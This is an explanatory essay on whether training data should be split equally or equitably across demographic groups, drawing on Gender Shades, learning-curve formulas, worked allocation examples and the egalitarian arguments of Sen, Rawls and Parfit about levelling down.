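# Equal or Equitable Shares of Training Data Across Demographic Groups

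## Training data, demographic groups and unequal errors

Machine-learning systems that process data about people often make more errors for some demographic groups than for others. A demographic group is a set of people whom a dataset labels as sharing an attribute such as sex, age, ethnicity or skin tone. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) collects examples from several fields. Five commercial speech-recognition systems got many more words wrong for Black speakers than for white ones, and six object classifiers did worse on pictures of household objects from lower-income countries. A common explanation is that the training data contained too few examples from the group the system serves badly. The natural remedy is to change how much data each group contributes, and there are two main approaches. Equal allocation gives every group the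 same amount, while equitable allocation gives each group whatever amount produces the intended results, which can mean more data for a group that is harder to learn from.

### Learning from labelled examples

A training set is a collection of labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with the correct answer, such as a photograph of a face with the label "female". A learning algorithm compares the model's answers with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average mismatch. The trained model has to work on inputs that were not in the training set, so from here on "error" means the fraction of new examples that the model gets wrong.

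Ordinary training reduces the model's average error across all examples, counting each example equally. If a group supplies 2% of the examples, the model's errors on that group make up a small part of the average, so the average can be low even if the model performs poorly for that group.

Reported results can mislead in the same way. Barocas and colleagues give an extreme example in which a system is tested on 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B, and gets every A right and every B wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy for group B is zero. Disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring and reporting performance separately for each group, would reveal the gap. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires this for clinical trials, by race, gender and age.

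The arithmetic is general. A group's population share is the fraction of the people the model will serve who belong to that group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write overall error as the sum of the group errors, each weighted by population share:

overall error = (population share of A × error on A) + (population share of B × error on B) + …

A group that makes up 5% of the population can have an error rate of 40% and add only two percentage points to the total, because the total is the average of the groups' error rates weighted by population share. This formula works for any measure that averages over individual people, but not for measures such as the area under the ROC curve, which depends on how well a model ranks people against one another.

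### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

The best-known demonstration of unequal errors is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label photographed faces as "male" or "female". Existing face benchmarks were poorly suited to this test because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, with types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

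| | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the benchmark | 100% | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Microsoft, error | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++, error | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM, error | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's row is a good place to watch the weighted sum at work. Multiplying each group's error by its fraction of the benchmark gives 7.39 + 3.00 + 1.65 + 0.09, or 12.1%. Darker-skinned women are about a fifth of the benchmark and account for three fifths of the mistakes. Now leave the service alone and change only the people. In IJB-A, darker-skinned women are 4.4% of the subjects and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. With that mix, the same four group errors would average out at about 5.1%, and the service would look more than twice as good without having improved at all. (The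 published figures for Face++ do not quite add up in this way: they give 9.2%, against a reported 10.0%.)

Differences in image quality do not explain away the gap. Portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, with less variation in pose, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose photographs were consistent and whose skin types varied most. In that group, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women but no darker-skinned men and no lighter-skinned people of either sex.

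The cause was harder to establish because none of the three companies disclosed its training data, so outsiders could not check how many darker-skinned women it contained. Buolamwini and Gebru offered a plausible guess that darker skin might go together with facial geometries or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training sets.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies in the original audit had released new versions within seven months of it. Error on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women.

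The companies shrank the gap within months, and more data was part of the reason. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training and benchmark datasets and had started new data collection efforts focused on skin tone, gender and age. But it also said it had improved the classifier, and it gave no group counts from before or after the changes. We therefore don't know how much of the improvement came from data, or whether the new training sets held equal numbers from each group.

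### Shares and learning curves

A group's share is the fraction of a training set that comes from that group. The allocation is the list of all groups' shares, which add up to one. A group's share can differ from its population share. If women are half the people a service will be used on but only 20% of its training photographs are of women, their population share is 0.5 and their share is 0.2.

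Rolf and colleagues varied each group's share of the training data in five datasets, ranging from skin-lesion images to book reviews, while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Over a wide middle range of allocations, the average error hardly changed, but the errors for individual groups could change considerably. A developer who looked only at the average would have had little reason to prefer one of these allocations to another.

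To predict how changing a group's share of the training data will affect its error, one needs the group's learning curve, which shows how error falls as training data are added. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve as the error on new data, averaged over many possible training sets of a given size, plotted against that size. They average because the result from a single random training set can be misleading. In practice, researchers estimate the curve by repeatedly training on random subsets of several sizes and testing on the data left out.

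Many learning curves roughly follow a power law, in which the error is a constant divided by some power of the number of examples, often plus a remainder that never goes away. The earlier studies reviewed in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) mostly have a power of one half or one. Take an invented group whose error is 2% + 200%/√n, where n is the number of training examples from that group:

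| Examples from the group | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 22% | 12% | 7% | 4.5% | 3.25% |

Each fourfold increase in the group's examples halves the part of the error above 2%. The first 300 extra examples reduce the error by 10 percentage points, while the last 19,200 reduce it by 1.25. The 2% is the error floor, which remains however much data of the same kind is added. The formula also simplifies by counting only the group's own examples, though data from other groups may help too, an effect known as transfer.

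Error does not always fall steadily as training data grows. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for a range of standard methods on 265 datasets and found that about 14% departed significantly from steady improvement with diminishing returns. In some of these, error rose to a peak before falling again, and in others it rose and never recovered. The share was 1.5% for decision trees and 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. These were tabular datasets, mostly much smaller than the image collections used to train face recognition systems. Still, it is better to assume that more data usually reduces error than that it always does.

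### Collecting, discarding and reweighting

Suppose a training set has 9,000 examples from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the developer wants the two groups to count equally. If both groups follow the invented curve above, error is about 4.1% for A and 8.3% for B.

The developer can collect 8,000 new examples from B, which lowers B's error to 4.1% and leaves A's unchanged. This is the expensive option, and Rolf and colleagues point out that targeted collection of data about people can also burden a group with extra surveillance or sidestep its consent.

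Discarding 8,000 of A's examples is cheaper and makes the shares equal immediately. But it equalizes the errors only by raising A's to 8.3%, while B's stays the same.

Reweighting keeps all 10,000 examples and has the algorithm count each mistake on B nine times as heavily as a mistake on A. Repeating every B example nine times has much the same effect. Either way, the training set still contains only 1,000 different examples from B, so the learning curve does not directly predict the effect. Large weights also make training less stable because a few examples have a lot of influence. The benefits vary across datasets.

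Collecting more examples from B increases both B's share and the size of the whole training set. To isolate the effect of share, an experimenter has to hold the total fixed, so that A loses an example whenever B gains one. In the experiments in *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), an annotated dataset for testing fairness in face detection, every training subset has the same number of images, and each result is the mean of three training runs. In *FairTalking-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also held the total fixed, training each deepfake video detector on 2,371 real and 2,372 fake videos, once with balanced demographics and once with a skewed mix. For one detector, TALL, a measure of how much false-alarm rates differ between groups fell from 49.4% with the skewed mix to 27.3% with the balanced one.

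### Why test sets are a separate matter

Wu and colleagues tested every version of a detector on the same balanced test set, a collection of examples used only for measurement, not training. If the test set had changed along with the training set, a higher score could have come from a better detector or an easier test.

Equal counts in a test set serve a different purpose from equal counts in a training set, because test examples are used only to estimate each group's error. The more test examples a group has, the more precise its estimate. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) uses a standard approximation for the margin of uncertainty, 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n), where m is the measured accuracy and n is the number of test examples from the group. If a test set has 950 people from group A and 50 from group B, and the measured accuracy is 90% for both, the margin is 1.6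 percentage points for A and 7 for B. With 500 people from each group, it is 2.2 points for both.

Even a striking result can be unreliable when it comes from a small group. Lighter-skinned women were 6.2% of the South African subset in *Gender Shades*, or about 27 people. A service with a true error rate of 10% would classify all 27 photographs correctly about one time in seventeen. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate comparable limits for a model's rate of unfavourable decisions in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a model turns down half of everyone, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals before the difference is statistically significant. If it turns down 90%, no group smaller than 35 can show a significant disadvantage, even if the model refuses every member.

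A balanced test set therefore measures each group's error with similar precision, whatever the population looks like. The plain average of those errors is not the population's overall error, but weighting each group's error by its share of the population gives that figure. The training data does not have to be balanced as well. For example, a test set with 500 people from each group can be used to evaluate a model trained on an 80/20 split.

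Even when a test set has equal numbers of photographs from each group, the comparison mixes demography with image quality if one group's photographs are darker or blurrier than another's. For this reason, the test images in *WIDER-FAIR* have the same spread of non-demographic difficulties in every group. Choosing equal error as a goal also needs justification. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when representative data reflect real-world disparities, and comparisons between groups may be invalid when the process that selected the data was biased.

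The case for equal counts in the training set depends on how similar the groups' learning curves are. If a second group's error is 2% + 400%/√n, it needs 6,400 examples to get down to 7%, compared with 1,600 for the group in the table. With equal counts, the second group will have the higher error, and equalizing the errors would require four times as much data from that group. In *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*, Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023) nevertheless score datasets on the assumption that a balanced one is the most fair, though they acknowledge that balance does not guarantee equal performance and may often not be ideal. Should a fair dataset hold equal numbers when one group needs more examples to reach the same accuracy?

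## Equal, proportional and equitable allocation

Whether equal numbers are fair depends on what the builder of a dataset wants the data to do for each group. Suppose a training set of N records covers K groups and group k supplies nₖ of the records, so that its share is sₖ = nₖ/N. Write pₖ for the group's population share, and Mₖ for the trained model's performance on the group, where higher is better (accuracy, for instance, which is one minus error). The allocations are then:

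- equal allocation: sₖ = 1/K for every group, so that with four groups each supplies a quarter of the records;
- proportional allocation: sₖ = pₖ for every group, so that the training set has the same mix of people as the population the model will serve;
- equitable allocation: whichever shares do best by a stated aim for the performances M₁, M₂ and so on, whatever the counts turn out to be.

Equal and proportional allocation require only a count, and they give the same shares only when all groups are the same size in the population. Equitable allocation requires an aim and some knowledge of the learning curves. If the aim is the same error for every group, the result is the equal-error allocation.

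### Four countries, one budget

Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, give an invented example in which these allocations conflict. A researcher has 1,000 units of money to label satellite images for a model that detects deforestation in four countries, which play the part of the groups. A label costs 2 units in country 3 and 1 unit elsewhere. Countries 1, 2 and 3 each cover 2 million square kilometres, and country 4 covers 1 million. Performance in a country is the square root of an effective number of images. An image from abroad counts as 0.3 of an image and a domestic one counts as 1, except in country 2, where a domestic image counts as only 0.5. For country 1 this gives

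M₁ = √(n₁ + 0.3n₂ + 0.3n₃ + 0.3n₄)

| How the researcher spends the budget | Images from countries 1, 2, 3, 4 | Performance in countries 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 19.5, 16.7, 19.5, 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Proportional to area | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 19.7, 16.7, 19.7, 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Equal performance | 133, 467, 133, 133 | 18.8, 18.8, 18.8, 18.8 | 18.8 |
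| Highest average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5, 17.3, 17.3, 25.5 | 21.4 |

Country 2 supplies 25% of the images under equal allocation, 29% under proportional allocation, 54% when the aim is equal performance, and none when the aim is the highest average. It scores higher with none of its own images (17.3) than with 200 of them (16.7). A researcher who skips the expensive country 3 can afford 1,000 images instead of 800, and the extra foreign images more than make up for the missing domestic ones. This result depends entirely on the 0.3, since country 2 would score zero if foreign images were no help. Cai and colleagues chose all these numbers, so the example shows that the allocations can differ, but not how often they do.

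### Equal resources or equal results

The disagreement is much older than machine learning. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a just distribution is proportional: equal people should get equal shares and unequal people unequal ones, and the quarrels are about which differences between people should count. The modern form of the dispute asks what egalitarians should want to equalize, and its best-known statement is a lecture by an economist, Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*

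Sen's main case is a disabled person who gets half as much well-being from any income as somebody else. A rule that maximizes total well-being will give the disabled person less income, because money does that person less good, so the person is disadvantaged by both the disability and the lower income. A rule that equalizes well-being will instead give the disabled person more. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed comparing people by their "primary goods", such as income, rights and opportunities, and by that measure the disability doesn't justify giving the person either more or less. Sen thought this a kind of fetishism about goods. People differ in health, climate, working conditions and body size, so the same goods do different amounts for them, and Sen thought the relation between the person and the goods was what mattered.

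Country 2 is much like Sen's disabled person, because it benefits half as much from each of its own images. Equal allocation does not adjust for this difference. Maximizing average performance leaves country 2 with no images, while equalizing performance gives it more than half of the total.

Sen added the qualification that someone who is worse off at every level of income may still gain more from the next unit of it, and this carries over to data. The second group at the end of the previous section, with an error of 2% + 400%/√n, is an example. Its error is higher than the first group's at every training set size, but it also falls faster, so an extra record reduces it more. If the two groups are equally large, a developer who wants the lowest average error and one who wants equal errors will both give the harder group more data, though they will disagree about how much. When a group has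 high error and also gains little from each new record, the first developer will give it less data and the second will give it more.

Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe, in *The Many Facets of Data Equity*, apply the same distinction to data systems. Equality, in their terms, means treating people the same regardless of need. Equity means treating people differently according to their endowments and needs, with equal outcomes as the goal. Data equity is what a builder achieves by avoiding two harms: making society's existing inequities worse, and introducing new ones. They divide it into four facets:

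- representation equity, which concerns gaps between the data and the world the data describe;
- feature equity, which concerns whether the dataset records the variables needed to describe every group (without a column for ethnicity, nobody can compute an ethnic group's share);
- access equity, which concerns who can see and use the data;
- outcome equity, which concerns what happens to people after deployment.

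The definition doesn't settle which allocation to use. A dataset that mirrors the world has proportional shares, whereas treatment according to need may call for quite different shares. One example from the same source is StreetBump, an app Boston released to report potholes from residents' phones. Better-off residents were more likely to own a smartphone and install the app, so the city sent its own crews to run it in poorer neighbourhoods, doing more work there to get a comparable record of the streets.

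### What "equitable" can aim at

Jagadish and colleagues also warn that no single mathematical constraint fully captures equity. In practice, the word covers several related aims, which lead to different datasets. Below, each aim is expressed as a formula over group performances, followed by how it ranks the options in two choices. The first choice, between (3, 2) and (10, 1), is Sen's. The second, between (1, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 4), comes from Cai and colleagues.

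| Aim | Formula | (3, 2) or (10, 1)? | (1, 1, 1) or (2, 3, 4)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | M₁ = M₂ = M₃ = … | (3, 2), which has the smaller gap | (1, 1, 1) |
| Best result for the worst-served group | maximize the smallest of M₁, M₂, … | (3, 2) | (2, 3, 4) |
| Priority for the worse off | maximize log M₁ + log M₂ + … | (10, 1) | (2, 3, 4) |
| Extra weight for groups excluded in the past | maximize a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + … | (10, 1), unless a₂ is more than 7 times a₁ | (2, 3, 4) |

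The maximin rule maximizes the lowest performance of any group. It comes from Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off members of society, though he measured their position in primary goods rather than accuracy. In the four-country example, the equal-performance allocation also satisfies maximin, because no other division of the 1,000 units raises the lowest country above 18.8. Equal performance and maximin lead to different allocations when one group's error floor is higher than everyone else's. More data can't then bring that group level with the others, so the only way to equalize errors is to worsen performance for the other groups.

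Sen objects that maximin ignores both "how much" and "how many". It ranks (3, 2) above both (10, 1) and (4, 1), although the better-off person loses 7 in the first case and only 1 in the second. The ranking would also be the same whether one person or a million bore that loss. Applied to a training set, maximin would rank an allocation that improves the worst-served group's accuracy by a tenth of a point above one that improves every other group's by ten points.

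A less extreme idea, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) starts from Thomas Nagel's case of a family with one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb where the healthy child will flourish, or to a city where the other child can get treatment. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the other would from the city. Nagel thought moving to the city was still more urgent because the child who would benefit there is worse off, though other considerations might outweigh this urgency. Parfit pointed out that someone who gives this kind of priority to the worse off can agree with Nagel without caring about equality at all.

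The formula for this priority view sums an increasing, concave function of each group's performance, meaning one that always rises but by less and less. The logarithm is a convenient choice. With it, raising a group from 50% to 60% accuracy counts about one and a half times as much as raising a group from 80% to 90%. Other concave functions give worse-off groups more or less priority, and the mathematics does not determine which one to use. As the priority grows without limit, the rule becomes maximin.

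Giving extra weight to groups that past research left out has a different justification, and it can work against the worst served. In the four-country example, Cai and colleagues give country 4 a weight of 1.5 and the rest a weight of 1, perhaps because earlier studies had neglected it. The best allocation becomes 143 images from country 1 and 857 from country 4. Performance rises from 25.5 to 30.0 in country 4, which was already one of the two best-served countries, drops from 25.5 to 20.0 in country 1, and stays at 17.3 in countries 2 and 3. Someone who thinks past neglect is itself a reason to give a group more will accept this, but someone who gives priority to the worse off won't.

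*Statistical Equity* (Mehrabi, Huang and Morstatter, 2020) also treats equity as compensation for the past, but applies it to a model's decisions rather than its accuracy. For each decision, the past rate plus the model's new rate must come to the same total for every group. If 60% of one group and 40% of another got loans in the historical data, the model has to approve the second group at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the first. A model could meet that condition with any mix of training data, so the condition does not directly set any group's share of the data.

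### Levelling down

Equal errors is the only aim in the table that ranks (1, 1, 1) above (2, 3, 4), even though every group does at least twice as well in the second case. A developer might hope to avoid this by caring about both equality and performance. Cai and colleagues write down one such compromise, which with equal weights for all the groups is

sum of the performances − b × (sum of each group's distance from the average)

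where b sets the strength of the penalty for inequality. The performances (1, 1, 1) score 3, with nothing to subtract. The performances (2, 3, 4) have an average of 3 and distances of 1, 0 and 1, so they score 9 − 2b. Once b is greater than 3, the formula ranks the uniformly worse result first.

Even a weaker penalty can lower the score when one group improves and the others stay the same. With b = 1, the performances (2, 2, 2) score 6, while (2, 2, 3) score only about 5.7, so a developer following the formula would turn down the improvement for the third group. With three groups, b must be below 0.75 for the score to rise whenever at least one group improves and none gets worse.

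Philosophers call this the levelling-down problem. Parfit argued that if inequality is bad in itself, it would be in one way better to blind everyone who can see, even though this would do nothing for people who are already blind. Most egalitarians reply that they also value well-being, so they would judge the change worse overall. Parfit (2012) answered that this reply is not enough, because a moral theory can also be implausible in what it counts as a reason. The compromise formula with a small b represents the egalitarians' position fairly well. It never selects the levelled-down result, but it still counts the smaller gap as a point in that result's favour.

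Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a routine by-product of the methods developers use to enforce fairness. They illustrate this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer. The system has lower recall for Black patients than for white ones, meaning that it catches a smaller fraction of those who will develop the disease. The developer first takes the Black patients whom the system labelled "low risk" with least confidence and relabels some of them "high risk". This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, which at some point become too many to accept. If a gap remains, the developer can still close it by relabelling some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This second change makes recall equal by missing more cancers among white patients, without helping any Black patient.

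Closing a gap between groups can lower one group's figure as well as raise the other's, because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality condition. Accuracy falls least when the model's least certain decisions are changed, and both groups have some of those. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes, enforcing three fairness measures in turn. Each time, the software closed the gap partly by raising the disadvantaged group's figure and partly by lowering the other group's, which readers can't see if a report gives only the size of the gap.

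These methods alter a model's decisions rather than its training data, but levelling down can also happen to data. Mittelstadt and colleagues reserve the term for losses that benefit nobody else. Discarding most of group A's examples, as in the previous section, qualifies because group B gains nothing. Moving records from A to B within a fixed total is not levelling down if B improves as a result.

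The priority formula rules out levelling down. The logarithms of (1, 1, 1) add up to 0 and those of (2, 3, 4) to about 3.2, and any improvement for one group that leaves the others no worse off will raise the total. This is because the logarithm always increases, while its concavity adds the priority given to helping the worse off.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard, a minimum rate constraint, which requires Mₖ ≥ t for every group and some chosen threshold t. Lowering the best group's figure does not help satisfy it. On the income dataset, they raised women's rate of favourable decisions to match men's without changing the men's rate, though levelling up in this way typically reduces accuracy more than the usual methods do. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026), in *OxEnsemble*, work with small medical-imaging datasets and let the developer choose either kind of target, for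 example a gap in recall of less than 2% or a recall of more than 70% in every group. They think the minimum is more relevant in the clinic, although the gap is more common in research. It is difficult to decide where to set a minimum, and a minimum does not limit inequality above the threshold.

Levelling down has defenders in special cases. During a lawsuit over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled the question, and supporters of same-sex marriage saw this as helpful. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a developer who similarly holds back a model's performance for the majority so that no one can sell it until it works for everyone else. They doubt that such cases are common. In cancer screening, recall can be raised for women without lowering it for men.

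### The argument for unequal shares

The case for giving a harder group a larger share has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are owed comparable service from a model, whichever group they belong to.
2. One group needs more training data than the others to get it.
3. A developer can move data to that group or collect more from it.
4. So that group's share of the training set should be larger.

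Levelling down is a problem for premise 1, because "comparable" service can be equally bad service. Some researchers defend strict equality of error by arguing that nobody deserves a higher chance of a wrong prediction than anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that this ignores the harm of making predictions worse for the group that had good ones. But the argument still works if premise 1 is replaced with a weaker one, based on a form of egalitarianism that Parfit describes. On this view, people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised up, but no claim that others be brought down.

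Equal accuracy can also hide unequal harm. A model might be 90% accurate for two groups while its errors are missed diagnoses in one and false positives in the other. The remedy is to define Mₖ by the type of error that matters most in the case at hand. For a deadly disease, that error is a missed diagnosis, so Mₖ would be recall.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that shifting records towards a small group can raise overall error. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and the shift cuts its error by 4 percentage points but raises everyone else's by half a point. Overall error rises by 0.275 points, because the half-point increase affects 95% of people. Someone who thinks every mistake counts the same will object to the shift. The defender of premise 1 has to say that a mistake matters more when it affects people whom the model already serves badly. This is the priority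 view again, and a person can reasonably reject it, or accept it and still think that the added error is too great here.

Premise 2 is a factual claim, and it is sometimes false, because a group's error may come from something that more data of the same kind won't repair. Pulse oximeters overestimated blood oxygen in patients from minority groups during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some triage systems have used the cost of past care as a stand-in for illness, although equally sick people with less access to care incur lower costs. Amazon once trained a hiring tool on data about its own employees. Few of them were women, and according to Jagadish and colleagues, those few had performed below their potential because of discrimination. Twice as many such records would have given the tool the same bias. The developer can test the premise by plotting a learning curve for each group. If the group's error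 is still falling as data are added, more data will help. If it has levelled off, the group needs better measurements or labels. Where transfer between groups is strong, as in country 2, another group's data may help a group more than its own.

Premise 3 faces problems of cost and consent. Rolf and colleagues' warning about surveillance, mentioned in the previous section, applies here. Jagadish and colleagues also point out that a long history of unfair treatment by doctors may make African Americans reluctant to take part in medical testing. The people from whom a developer needs the most data may have the best reasons to refuse. Sometimes very little data exists, as with some of the groups that Rystrøm and colleagues study, which have fewer than 100 positive cases. The StreetBump crews are an encouraging counterexample because the city did the extra work itself and asked nothing more of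 residents, but photographing a road is much easier than recruiting patients. When a developer can't get new data, it can only change each group's share of a fixed total, so improving results for one group makes them worse for others.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a group can get more data without getting a larger share. On the two invented curves, 2% + 200%/√n and 2% + 400%/√n, the errors are 7% and 12% with 1,600 records from each group, and 3.25% and 4.5% with 25,600 from each. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 1.25 while the shares stay equal. So the argument supports a larger share when the total is fixed, or when money is tight enough that each record for one group means one fewer for another. That is usually the case, but a developer with enough data can sometimes shrink the gap while keeping shares equal.

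Another advantage of equal shares is that outsiders can check them. Parfit remarks that when someone divides publicly owned goods unequally, others may rightly suspect favouritism, so equality becomes the default and any departure from it needs a reason. A group's greater need for data is a good reason, but the developer then has to show the learning curves as evidence of that need.

### What to count

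There is no single obvious way to measure a share, although everything above assumes there is. A dataset with 1,000 photographs from each of two groups may show 1,000 people from one and only ten from the other, which matters a good deal in face recognition, so a builder could equalize either people or records. A builder could also equalize spending. If Cai and colleagues' researcher spent 250 units on each country, the expensive country 3 would supply only 125 images and the others 250 each. By their formula, the four countries would then score 20.9, 17.7, 18.7 and 20.9. Both the average and the lowest score would be higher than with 200 images from each country, but country 3 would do worse, only because its images cost more to label.

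Text shows most clearly how much the choice of unit matters. Developers often report the size of multilingual training sets in bytes. Under UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while a character in a non-Latin script takes at least two. Languages also differ in how many characters they need to express the same thing. In *A Bit of a Problem*, Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) measured the combined effect as a "byte premium", the ratio of bytes two languages use for translations of the same passages. Burmese takes 5.10 times as many bytes as English for the same content and Georgian 4.34 times as many, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

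A training set that is half English and half Burmese by bytes is about 84% English and 16% Burmese by content. To contain equal content in each language, it would need to be about 84% Burmese by bytes, and anyone auditing it by file size would think it badly skewed towards Burmese.

Content may not be the right unit either. Some of the premium comes from inefficient encoding. When Arnett and colleagues compressed the texts with a standard program, a premium of 4.0 fell to about 1.7. In their tests, figures adjusted for the premium were somewhat better than raw ones at predicting how well multilingual models perform in each language, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

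## What makes one group harder to learn from

The case for giving a group a larger share depends on that group needing more data than others to reach the same accuracy. But a group can be harder to learn from in several ways, and more data helps with only some of them. The model's error on that group may start higher, fall more slowly as the group's data is added, fall less with data from other people, or level off at a higher value.

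### The parameters of a learning curve

Rolf and colleagues put these possibilities into one formula:

error on the group = σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. The invented curve used earlier, 2% + 200%/√n, is the case where σ² = 2, p = 1/2, τ = 0 and δ = 0.02.

To see what the parameters mean, imagine someone learning to understand how people speak in several towns by talking to the residents.

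- σ sets the size of the error that only the group's own data can reduce. It is large for a town where accents vary from street to street, because a few conversations cover only a few accents.
- p is the rate at which the group's own data reduce that error. It is low if residents use thousands of rare local words, since each conversation explains one or two and leaves the rest.
- τ and q are the size and rate for the error that data from any group can reduce. If a town speaks an unrelated language, conversations elsewhere are no help, and nearly all the reducible error is in the σ term.
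- δ is the error floor. If the phone line to the town is bad, some words stay inaudible however many calls the learner makes.

The table below compares an easy group with three invented groups that are harder for different reasons. Only a group's own data count here.

| Group | Error | At 1,600 examples | At 6,400 | At 25,600 | Examples needed for 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% + 200%/√n_g | 7% | 4.5% | 3.25% | 1,600 |
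| Larger σ | 2% + 400%/√n_g | 12% | 7% | 4.5% | 6,400 |
| Slower rate | 2% + 63.2%/n_g^0.25 | 12% | 9.1% | 7% | 25,600 |
| Higher floor | 7% + 200%/√n_g | 12% | 9.5% | 8.25% | no number is enough |

With 1,600 examples from each, the three harder groups look the same, but only the first two can ever get down to 7%.

Rolf and colleagues also work out a case in which other groups' data help a great deal. Suppose an outcome depends on d features in the same way for everyone, but each group has its own starting level. Only the group's own n_g records help estimate its starting level, and error in that estimate adds about 1/n_g to the total error, as a fraction of the unavoidable error. All n records help estimate the features' effects, and error in those estimates adds about d/n. With 50 features, 400 records from the group and 10,000 overall, these additions are 0.25% and 0.5%. If the model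 were trained on the group's 400 records alone, the addition for the features would be about 12.5%.

Curves from real data are harder to interpret. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to pictures of animals and vehicles, p was about one half for both groups and τ was close to zero. Doubling a group's own pictures cut the σ term by about 30%, and the other group's pictures hardly mattered. For reviews of fantasy books, p was 0.02, so doubling the reviews cut that term by only about 1%. A term that shrinks this slowly looks almost exactly like a floor, and the fit's estimate of the floor itself wasn't very informative, at practically zero with an uncertainty of 0.72 rating points. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the individual values.

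The formula also wrongly assumes that other groups' data never do harm. In a collection of skin-lesion images, one source study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Leaving that study out raised the AUROC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one.

### Bias, variance and noise

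A learning curve shows how error changes with the amount of training data, but not why. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag divide each group's error into three parts. Training the same algorithm on many random training sets of the same size produces models that give somewhat different answers for the same person. The main prediction is the average of these answers, or the majority vote when the answer is yes or no. The optimal prediction is the best anyone could make from the recorded inputs.

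- Variance (V) is the error that comes from individual models straying from the main prediction.
- Bias (B) is the error that comes from the main prediction differing from the optimal one.
- Noise (N) is the error that even the optimal prediction makes, because people with identical records can have different outcomes.

The gap between groups 1 and 2 is then

gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

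The differences can cancel, so a small gap does not prove that the groups are equally easy. (For yes-or-no answers, variance sometimes counts as negative, because a model that strays from a wrong majority vote is right.)

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) also covers wrong labels, which Chen and colleagues leave aside, and separates random labeling mistakes from systematic ones.

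| Source of error | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | few examples from a varied group | more examples |
| Bias | a straight-line model for a group whose outcomes follow a curve | a more flexible model, or features that make the pattern simpler |
| Noise | no record of the hormone levels that affect an outcome | additional or better features |
| Random label mistakes | typing errors in a diagnosis column | better labels, or more examples |
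| Systematic label mistakes | doctors who miss a disease more often in one group | better labels |

Random labeling mistakes tend to average out, so a model can still learn the right rule, though it needs more examples. The same mistakes in a test set make the model look worse than it is. A model trained on systematic mistakes learns a wrong rule, and if the test labels contain them too, the test won't reveal the problem.

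More data of the same kind mostly reduces variance. The floor δ is the noise plus any bias that remains with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups have different amounts of noise, no model can equalize their errors without either new information or added bias or variance. In practice, adding bias or variance usually means making predictions worse for the group with the lower error.

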